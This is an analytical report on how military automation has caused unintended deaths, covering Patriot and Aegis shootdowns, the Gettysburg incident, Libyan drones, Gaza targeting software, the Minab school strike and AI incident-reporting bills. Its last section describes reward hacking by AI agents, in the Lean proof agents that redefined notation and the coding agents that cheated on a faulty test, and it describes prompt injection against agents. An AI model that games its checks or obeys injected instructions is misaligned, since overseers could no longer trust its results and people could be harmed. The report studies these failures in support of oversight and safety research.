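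The Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, which is much better than one error in a thousand. Yet Hawley counts only eleven engagements, so nearly one in five destroyed a friendly aircraft. The number of flights also understates the difficulty, because one aircraft could pass several of the roughly 60 batteries. The Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, and at two million sightings, an error rate of one in a million would still produce two mistakes. Flight counts also omit the false tracks that interference can produce where there is no object.

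The same software would be trustworthy in a war where missiles were as common as friendly aircraft. If 500 of each were in the air, a classifier that mistook one aircraft in a thousand for a missile would raise 500 true alarms and, on average, half a false one. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the designers of the Patriot's automatic mode had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system built for conditions more like these. Safeguard was meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where an object on the expected path was very likely to be a warhead and a commander would accept almost any risk to stop it. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly.

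Firing can be the right choice even when an alarm is probably false. Suppose a missile would kill ten people if the crew let it through, and a friendly aircraft carries two. To minimise expected deaths, the crew should fire whenever the chance of a missile exceeds 2 in 12, or about 17 per cent. If the missile might carry a chemical warhead, as the coalition feared in Iraq, the threshold is lower. It was therefore reasonable for the Army to want fast reactions. But the crews needed to know roughly how likely an alarm was to be genuine, and the Army had taught them to trust it.

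A second, independent check can eliminate most false alarms. If only one friendly aircraft in twenty failed to answer an IFF challenge, and those failures were unrelated to the software's errors, the 41 false alarms would fall to about two. The Tornado was one of the aircraft that didn't answer. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly" across the war, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In the F/A-18 case, the second battery's report looked like an independent check, but if the same interference or software caused both reports, the second was much weaker evidence than the operators believed.

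A weapon that understood the war might have done better, because it could have considered that no Iraqi aircraft were flying and that coalition jets came home along that route every night. But people could have accounted for much of this without giving the machine any understanding. Engineers could have narrowed the criteria to the threat from Iraq, as the British board thought they should have, and planners could have set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board proposed.

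### The Vincennes and the missing number

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a US Navy system that tracks threats and fires missiles at them, and can also run automatically. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The software was not obviously at fault. According to Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), the official inquiry, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend.

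Investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people who expect an attack to interpret what they see as one. Ding cites later studies that put more weight on overloaded operators and awkward displays. The Aegis screen showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. In the middle of a battle, operators had to work that out by comparing readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad.

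Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, foresaw this problem. He had served on ships with earlier versions of the technology and wanted the display to show the rate of change. He recalls "literally screaming at my boss" about it, but he lost the argument. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft. When the crew asked about the old number, they would then have got an answer about the wrong plane.

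The ship's system had the correct altitudes, but the people who needed them couldn't easily tell from them whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. It is therefore true, but too simple, to say that the machine's data were right and the humans were wrong. The case also counts against the view that a system's lack of understanding is the whole problem, because the sailors knew what an airliner was and why it mattered, and still shot one down.

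Realistic trials might have exposed some of this. Three weeks after the disaster, the General Accounting Office, the congressional watchdog, reported that crews in Aegis trials could work out the general direction, timing and type of the mock attacks in advance. An operator who knows what is coming has little need to study the altitude readings. The report used interviews from before the disaster, so hindsight can't explain its criticisms.

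### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, compares the two services. Patriot and Aegis have similar capabilities. Both let operators identify a track by hand or leave that to the software, and both can either propose a target for a person to engage or fire at it unless a person intervenes.

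The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves hardly any time to decide. Its training relied on "rote drills", and crews took confidence from the Patriot's reputation in the 1991 Gulf War, which was less well founded than they knew. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the Army first claimed 45 interceptions of Iraqi Scud missiles and later cut the number to 24, while the director of a congressional study found good evidence for between none and four.

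The Navy tended to rely on people. In an Aegis engagement, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can identify it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that their IFF equipment may well be faulty.

The contrast is real but less sharp than it first looks. The manual came out three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it may reflect lessons from it and can't show how the ship's crew had learned to think. Under the manual, sailors must also assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives. A sailor who followed that rule might well have fired at the Tornado too.

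According to CSET, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person approved the attack on a wrongly identified track, so automatic mode was not the Army's only problem. Hawley argues that automated weapons become fully automatic in practice when the crew hasn't had enough training to challenge them. A handful of accidents is too little evidence to judge which service's approach was safer overall, particularly since ships and Patriot batteries face different threats.

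Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 working paper on people and automation in air defence. He urged caution with the automatic mode, but his warning had no effect. After the Gulf War, he says, the Army used less experienced Patriot crews and gave them less training. When a specialist on the Army's investigation read the paper after the 2003 shootdowns, he told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened.

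In response to the deaths, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews how to question a classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, and that similar mistakes still happened in trials of new software when events did not follow the script.

### The Gettysburg

The Navy's preference for human judgement was tested on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier. The cruiser was running air defence for a carrier group fighting Yemen's Houthi rebels in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet moments after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

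Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation into how the Gettysburg came to fire on two friendly jets. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing on and off for weeks. Sailors on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and they labelled the two jets "unknown". The crew then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave any order to hold fire.

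As with the Tornado, a missing signal misled the crew. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was broken, so they had no reason to discount the lack of a signal. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the rest of its group.

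Investigators still put most of the blame on the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they cited "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly. The captain therefore had a better chance of making the right decision than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

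U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup for the captain and poor cohesion, and does not mention broken equipment. Yet Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem existed across the fleet and that they had spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis since the incident. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, was more open than this public account about responsibility higher in the chain of command, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the carrier group.

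### A gun with nothing to identify

A weapon can also kill the wrong people without any person or software misidentifying them as a target. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at the South African Army's training ground at Lohatlha, a computer-controlled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung out of its firing sector and killed nine soldiers. The official inquiry reportedly traced the accident to a small pin that had sheared inside the gun, though some early reports had suspected the software.

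If so, better target recognition would have made no difference. A physical stop that kept the barrels from turning towards people might have saved them, whether the fault was in a pin or in the software.

### Did the commander on the day have control?

A defender of the tool view can fairly attribute all these deaths to people. Programmers wrote the criteria that a Tornado met, and managers left a useful number off the Aegis display. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. No machine in these cases wanted anything, and nearly every failure appears on the directive's list of ordinary causes.

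The reply is right about where the failures came from, which is useful because people can fix a display or a training course. But it doesn't follow that the commander had control at the time.

The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held its fire, but it couldn't know that the aircraft's IFF had failed, and it couldn't see the wider air traffic that might have made it suspicious. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case had good control while the launchers were on standby, but lost it by forgetting, or never knowing, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The captain of the Vincennes could have stopped the attack, and the ship's computers held the evidence for doing so, but the display made that evidence hard to use. The Gettysburg's captain came closest to having control, since investigators thought he could have understood and made up for the faults in his equipment and crew,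 but even he was working with sailors who believed that the IFF was fine.

Human decisions can account for every part of an accident even if nobody was in control of the weapon when it fired. Jaffe's boss had a say in how the Vincennes's crew would read altitudes more than a decade before the ship shot down flight 655. Whoever shipped the Patriot battery's radios late affected what its crew knew on the night of 23 March. None of these people could foresee the particular engagement, and the officers who faced it couldn't redesign the screen or fetch the radios.

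Better preparation would often give the commander that control, but it amounts to stricter conditions on deployment. An army could forbid a battery from firing at possible anti-radiation missiles until its communications worked. It could also require a fresh IFF check after take-off, as the head of RAF Strike Command recommended after the Tornado inquiry. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that if Patriots couldn't tell a missile from an aeroplane, "they need much more restrictive rules of engagement". He based this on what the system could not do, and didn't need a view on whether it had goals.

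Strict rules also have drawbacks. After White's death the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, and the batteries launched nothing more for the rest of the invasion. But a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission from another headquarters, so the rule made the batteries nearly useless, and Hawley thinks it was lucky that Iraq had stopped firing. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would probably have saved the Tornado and weakened missile defence much less, because the batteries would still have been free to shoot at ballistic missiles.

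## What do recent incidents with drones, drone boats and targeting software show?

The air-defence accidents are fairly easy to study because official investigators published much of what they found. Since about 2020, armies have used newer systems that rely more on software to find targets. Governments have published far less about what went wrong with these, and in some well-known cases outsiders can't tell whether the software played any part.

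### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting there a year earlier, when forces of the UN-recognised government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating troops, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

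The panel's wording doesn't establish that a machine attacked people on its own, although many newspapers took it to mean that one had for the first time. The "or" leaves open whether remotely piloted drones or autonomous weapons made any particular attack, and the remark about programming describes what the weapons could do. The panel didn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating autonomously. STM's chief executive told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei later that year that the drone can't select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, although it had also advertised the drone's onboard machine learning.

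Wreckage does little to settle the dispute. Investigators could infer that nobody was steering the Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia because it had no antenna. But a Kargu-2 has a radio link, and its wreckage looks much the same whether or not anyone was using that link. Only the operators' records could show how the drones were set, and nobody has published them.

The case is also weak evidence about safety, because the panel didn't report that the drones hit anyone their users wanted to spare. At most, it shows that an army may have used an autonomous weapon against people in 2020.

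### Drone boats off California

The US Navy's trouble with drone boats is better documented, though the main account comes from journalists, not an official report. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California in July. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled one, shot over its deck and crashed back into the water. Saronic made one of the boats and BlackSea made the other.

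A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the drone boat's engine suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea. Rescuers pulled the captain out, apparently without serious injury.

A person familiar with the tests told Reuters that both incidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then suspended a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers.

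The boats are a good example of unintended behaviour in systems with hardly any agency, and of a fault between components that might each pass a test on their own. They also support the case for testing, since the Navy learned about the problem when the other boat was empty. But a sudden start under tow is dangerous even in a trial, so being experimental is a poor reason to waive safety conditions.

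### Target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, the dispute is about software that recommends targets for people to approve. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on one such program, Lavender, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another program, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

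The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's suggestions by hand and found about 90 per cent of them accurate. It then allowed wide use of the list with little further checking. Those wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That would be only one in 600 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people. But as with the Patriot's alarms, a low error rate can still mean many mistakes.

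The Israeli military denies the central claim. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. It also said analysts examine each target independently. It doesn't dispute that it uses software to help find targets, and had publicised the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly.

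Both sides agree that a human approved the strikes but disagree about how much they checked first. The officers' account is detailed and comes from several people, but they were anonymous, and the 10 per cent figure depends on whom the army counted as a militant. No published inquiry appears to have traced a particular death to an error in either program.

The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, commanders accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant. The military disputed this too. Under that rule, many civilians would have died even if the software's list had been perfectly accurate.

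### The school in Minab

The most important case from the 2026 Iran campaign is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that Iranian state media put the dead at 168, most of them children. Other reports of the state media's count add 14 adults. There is no final independent count.

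American responsibility is fairly well established. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. Admiral Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

The Pentagon's databases still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and there was a fair amount of public information about it. Reviewers who relied on the old information and didn't compare recent images with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

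Later reporting is more critical of the commanders. In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military also missed a note that one of its targets was a school.

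No public evidence shows that AI chose the school or caused the mistake. The military did use AI in the campaign. Its main targeting platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, lets officers plan a strike in minutes. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was probably not to blame. Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, reached the same conclusion in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), but warned that AI recommendations can make officers more inclined to agree than to question.

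If CNN's sources are right, Minab was close to the opposite of automation bias, because the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it. The software's design still matters, because the platform allowed a commander to approve a strike despite a warning that the record was stale. Tools that produce targets faster than analysts can recheck them may also have made it more tempting to skip the checks, but nobody has shown that this happened at Minab.

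In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the compound next door. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's finding that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

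The mission's "intended" and CNN's "accidental" can both be accurate, because commanders apparently meant to hit that building but didn't know it was a school, or didn't bother to find out. Minab therefore resembles the example of a school mistaken for a barracks, which might not count as an unintended engagement under Directive 3000.09.

The mission also examined a strike the same day on a sports complex and houses in the town of Lamerd. The strike killed 22 people, and US Central Command denies carrying it out. None of the published findings attributes any part of it to AI.

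After Minab, the military made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September. The changes help the software flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct errors in the underlying databases by itself.

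These changes are sensible and may well catch another school before it is hit. But commanders reportedly had warnings in February too. More flags will help only if somebody has to deal with them before the strike, for example by getting a recent image of any building whose record is more than a year old.

### What incident records leave out

Even members of Congress have struggled to find out what happened at Minab. An officer from outside Central Command investigated the strike and reportedly submitted findings in April. According to Cohen, Central Command then held on to the report and showed the details to only a handful of officers, although its interviews might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official gave a more innocent explanation, saying that the failures went back years and needed further examination.

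The Pentagon also hadn't ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review by early July. Sources told Cohen that the lack of one was unprecedented for such a notable strike, while the official said the separate investigation was meant to replace the review. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still hadn't released them when the UN mission reported in September.

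Minab attracted attention because so many children died. People outside the unit will usually not hear about a recommendation that an analyst rejects at the last moment, or a drone that turns towards the wrong truck and runs out of battery. No federal programme comprehensively collects reports of AI incidents, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (Brown, 2026). The public record therefore consists mostly of cases that killed many people, left wreckage or upset someone enough that they contacted a journalist.

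Such a record can show that a kind of failure is possible. One boat that accelerates under tow is enough to refute the claim that it can't happen. A detailed inquiry can also show how a failure happened and what would have stopped it. What the record can't provide is a failure rate. Suppose people use a system *N* times, it fails with probability *p* each time, and someone reports a share *r* of the failures. The expected number of reports is then

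*N* × *p* × *r*

Ten reports would fit a system that failed once in 10,000 uses, if there were 100,000 uses and people reported every failure, equally as well as one that failed once in ten uses, if there were 1,000 uses and people reported one failure in ten. Without the number of uses (*N*) and the share of failures reported (*r*), nobody can tell a reliable system from an unreliable one. If an army starts to encourage reporting, *r* will go up and its systems will seem to get worse.

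With targeting software, it's also hard to know which uses were uneventful. If an officer accepts a wrong address and the bomb lands on it, the strike may be recorded as a success. Dividing one known mistake by the roughly 5,500 targets that American forces hit in the first twelve days of the Iran war gives an error rate of about 0.02 per cent, but this counts every target that nobody has checked from the ground as correct. It also includes targets that AI didn't help to find.

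Targeting without AI has the same problem. The New York Times obtained a hidden Pentagon archive of civilian deaths from the American air war in the Middle East. In one 2015 case, American forces saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position in Ramadi, Iraq, and struck the building. A review found that the object was a child. None of the deadly failures the newspaper lists led to a finding of wrongdoing. Judging whether AI makes targeting better or worse requires a reliable error rate for people working without it, and the archive suggests that official findings won't provide one.

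Controlled tests are better for measuring rates, because the testers know the right answers and count every attempt. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. These figures are too old to describe Maven in late 2026, but they show that an average can hide much worse performance in the conditions a particular unit faces, such as fog.

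Another weakness is classifying each case as either human error or malfunction. Semafor's headline attributes the Minab strike to human error. The reported failures were mostly human, but the software also let someone continue after ignoring a warning. If investigators record only "human error", the obvious remedy is to discipline or retrain someone, and nobody asks whether the platform should have blocked the strike. If they record the drone-boat collision only as a software fault, they may not examine how the people running the test communicated.

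The label can also serve somebody's interests. A supplier would rather blame the operator, and an officer may prefer to blame the supplier. People who hold the tool view think every failure is ultimately human, so they may stop investigating once they have identified a person responsible.

The Pentagon is also short of people to do this work. The office it put in charge of responsible AI in 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a study by the congressional watchdog reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Hegseth had also sharply cut back a separate office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to Michigan Public.

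### Proposals to collect reports

Members of both houses of Congress proposed better records of AI incidents in the defence bill for fiscal 2027. On 27 May 2026, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee published a draft that would require the Pentagon to set up a single programme for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The secretary of defense would choose an official to run it.

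The draft defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse. A vulnerability is a weakness or "systemic issue" that could, among other things, affect a mission or create a safety risk. Soldiers, civilian employees and contractors could make protected reports.

Brown, a lawyer at a firm that advises contractors, calls these definitions incredibly broad and warns that companies may become more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government. Both concerns are reasonable, but narrow definitions would exclude too much. Even the broad ones might not count Minab as an incident. If the software gave a correct warning and people bypassed it, the AI system arguably caused no harm and stayed within its limits. The outdated database could count as a vulnerability if officials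 regarded it as part of the AI system.

The protection for people who report in good faith is weaker than it sounds, because the draft promises only that they won't face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". A company could still worry that officials would find another reason to act against it.

According to Liang, the central record in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would cover failures, near misses and unintended behaviour. Near misses are especially useful because they are usually more common than disasters and the people involved survive to explain what happened. "Unintended behaviour" is also a useful category because an operator can report that a boat accelerated unexpectedly before working out who was at fault.

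As Brown and Liang describe them, neither proposal would count uneventful uses, so neither would produce a failure rate by itself. But analysts could estimate how often crews used a system from the targeting records that the Senate text requires, and could check a random sample of strikes that nobody had complained about. This would take time and money, but it would reveal much more than waiting for complaints.

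Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Senate on 2 June. Its definition of an incident mostly covers security problems, such as the theft of a model or tampering with its training data, but it also includes deceptive behaviour and "unauthorized autonomous action" by a model. A strike based on an old record would not fit that definition well. Other parts of the bill are more relevant to Minab because they would require logs, realistic tests and a senior official's approval for AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that only recommends targets.

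In October, senators from both parties proposed reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Contractors are well placed to report faults they find in a model. But they may know very little about what happened when the military used it, as Anthropic found after the raid into Venezuela, so their reports can't replace reports from the units that use the model.

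None of these proposals appears to have become law as of early December. The Senate failed to open debate on its defence bill in July, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying the leaders of both armed services committees in October (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). POGO, a group that monitors government spending and misconduct, describes the bill as "almost done", but negotiators could still drop or weaken the reporting provisions.

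## How can a system without goals do something nobody intended?

When a drone boat accelerates under tow, people blame a fault rather than a goal. Other unintended behaviour looks more purposeful, such as when a program exploits a loophole in its own test or an autopilot steers a drone steadily away from its target. Engineers can explain much of this behaviour without assuming that the machine had a goal. The cause may be a badly chosen measure of success, an input unlike the training data, an enemy's deception, or the way several automated systems react to one another.

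### A high score for the wrong thing

Suppose engineers train a patrol drone's software to find enemy trucks along a road. They award one point for each truck it logs and deduct a tenth of a point for each kilometre it flies, to save the battery. Three ways of spending an hour then earn these scores:

| What the drone does | Trucks logged | Kilometres flown | Score | Different trucks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
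| Patrols the whole road | 6 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Hovers over one parked truck and logs it every minute | 60 | 0 | 60 | 1 |
| Stays on the ground | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training procedure tries small changes to the software and keeps those that raise the score. One version happens to linger over a truck and logs it three times. That earns extra points, so lingering becomes more common, and after enough rounds the drone only hovers. A spreadsheet could make the same selection by finding the highest score, without wanting anything.

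The engineers could count each truck only once, which cuts the score for hovering to 1. But if the software treats a truck as new whenever it comes back into view, the drone can fly a one-kilometre loop around the same truck and gain 0.9 points each time. Thirty loops earn 27 points, still far more than the intended patrol earns.

Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks "while violating its intent". It also happens with checks that look much harder to fool than a truck counter. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that had to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. A filter blocked four Lean commands that allowed cheating, but not the one for defining new notation. An agent could therefore redefine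 a theorem's symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true while its text stayed the same. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A system can also have the right measure of success and learn the wrong way to meet it. Software that sorts pictures into missile launchers and lorries might give a picture two points for a sandy background and one for a long tube on top of the vehicle, then report a launcher if the total is at least two. It would get every training picture right if all the launchers in them had tubes and stood on sand, while all the lorries were on tarmac and had no tubes.

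Then a lorry stops on a beach. It scores two, so the software reports a launcher. A real launcher on a motorway scores one, so it is mistaken for a lorry. Nothing has broken, and the software is applying the same rule that worked perfectly in training.

More pictures from the same photo shoot wouldn't expose the problem, because sand and launchers would still appear together. Testers have to vary one thing at a time, for instance by photographing the same lorry on both surfaces. A real image classifier has millions of learned numbers instead of the two in this example, so engineers can't tell which clues it uses just by reading them.

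The software's confidence score may not help either. Many classifiers divide their confidence among the categories they have, so one trained only on launchers and lorries has to label a fairground ride as one or the other. Even when every object fits a category, most alarms can be false if real targets are rare, as with the Patriot.

### Decoys and false signals

An enemy who knows which clues a weapon relies on can supply them. The software above would give the full three points to a plywood lorry with a drainpipe on its roof, parked on sand. A small heater inside might also fool an infrared sensor. The weapon would then destroy a decoy while working as designed.

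Deception is more dangerous when it changes where the weapon goes. A satellite navigation receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal, which travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. Spoofing means sending the receiver false signals. The enemy first copies the real signals at slightly higher power, so that the receiver follows the copies, and then gradually changes their timing. The receiver's calculated position might drift east while the drone is still on course. The autopilot then steers west to correct the supposed error, perhaps over a village. Jamming only drowns out the signal, so the software has a chance to detect the problem.

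Language-model agents have a version of this weakness called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An agent that summarises captured documents, for example, might find an instruction to leave a certain bridge off the target list. Gray Swan, an American AI security company, tests for this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in safety tests. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the weakest model had a 94.3 per cent chance of giving way to at least one of 15 different attacks, while the strongest had a 2.3 per cent chance.

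Even 2.3 per cent is less comforting in a war, because an enemy can keep trying. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, about one in 650 would succeed against the strongest model, and an enemy who made a thousand attempts would have a nearly 80 per cent chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, since a defence that stops one attack tends to stop similar ones, but an enemy can also study the failures and design better attacks.

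### Systems that set one another off

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9 per cent below its opening level, much of that within minutes, and regained most of the loss by the end of the day. In a joint report that September, US financial regulators traced this "flash crash" largely to automated trading.

An investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them within seconds, often to one another. Those resales counted as volume, so the company's program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If resales raised the volume to 20,000, it would sell 1,800, even though no new long-term buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period,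 the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

As prices plunged, other automated systems stopped trading, as their owners had programmed them to do in unusual conditions. That left even fewer buyers. The fall in the futures market ended after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. Economists still disagree about how much his orders mattered compared with other factors. But the feedback between the selling program and the trading volume it helped create didn't require any program to malfunction.

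Armed forces could build a similar loop without knowing it. Suppose one country's air-defence radar automatically locks on to any aircraft near the border. A neighbour's drones automatically jam any radar that locks on to them, and the first country's missile battery treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires. Each rule is defensible, but together they can lead to an exchange of fire if wind blows a drone off course. Directive 3000.09 requires testing for emergent behaviour, but testers can't include an adversary's secret software in their tests. There is also no third party that can pause both armies for five seconds, as a financial exchange can pause trading.

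### Cheating on coding tests

Researchers can study language-model agents more closely than most weapons, because they can run an agent thousands of times and record each step. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) uses this approach to test whether specification gaming spreads from one agent to another. Its 17 experiments included about 20,000 agents, four-fifths of which ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

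Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. Vaid counted it as cheating when an agent broke this rule to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. "Cheating" here describes the submitted code and implies nothing about the agent's motives.

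When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. With no example to follow, 30 out of 68 lone agents cheated when Vaid told them in one sentence that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Of the agents with an empty team record and no such sentence, 4 out of 68 cheated.

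Rejecting the cheats deterred only some agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Early warnings from honest agents worked much better. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Once the check had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

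The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

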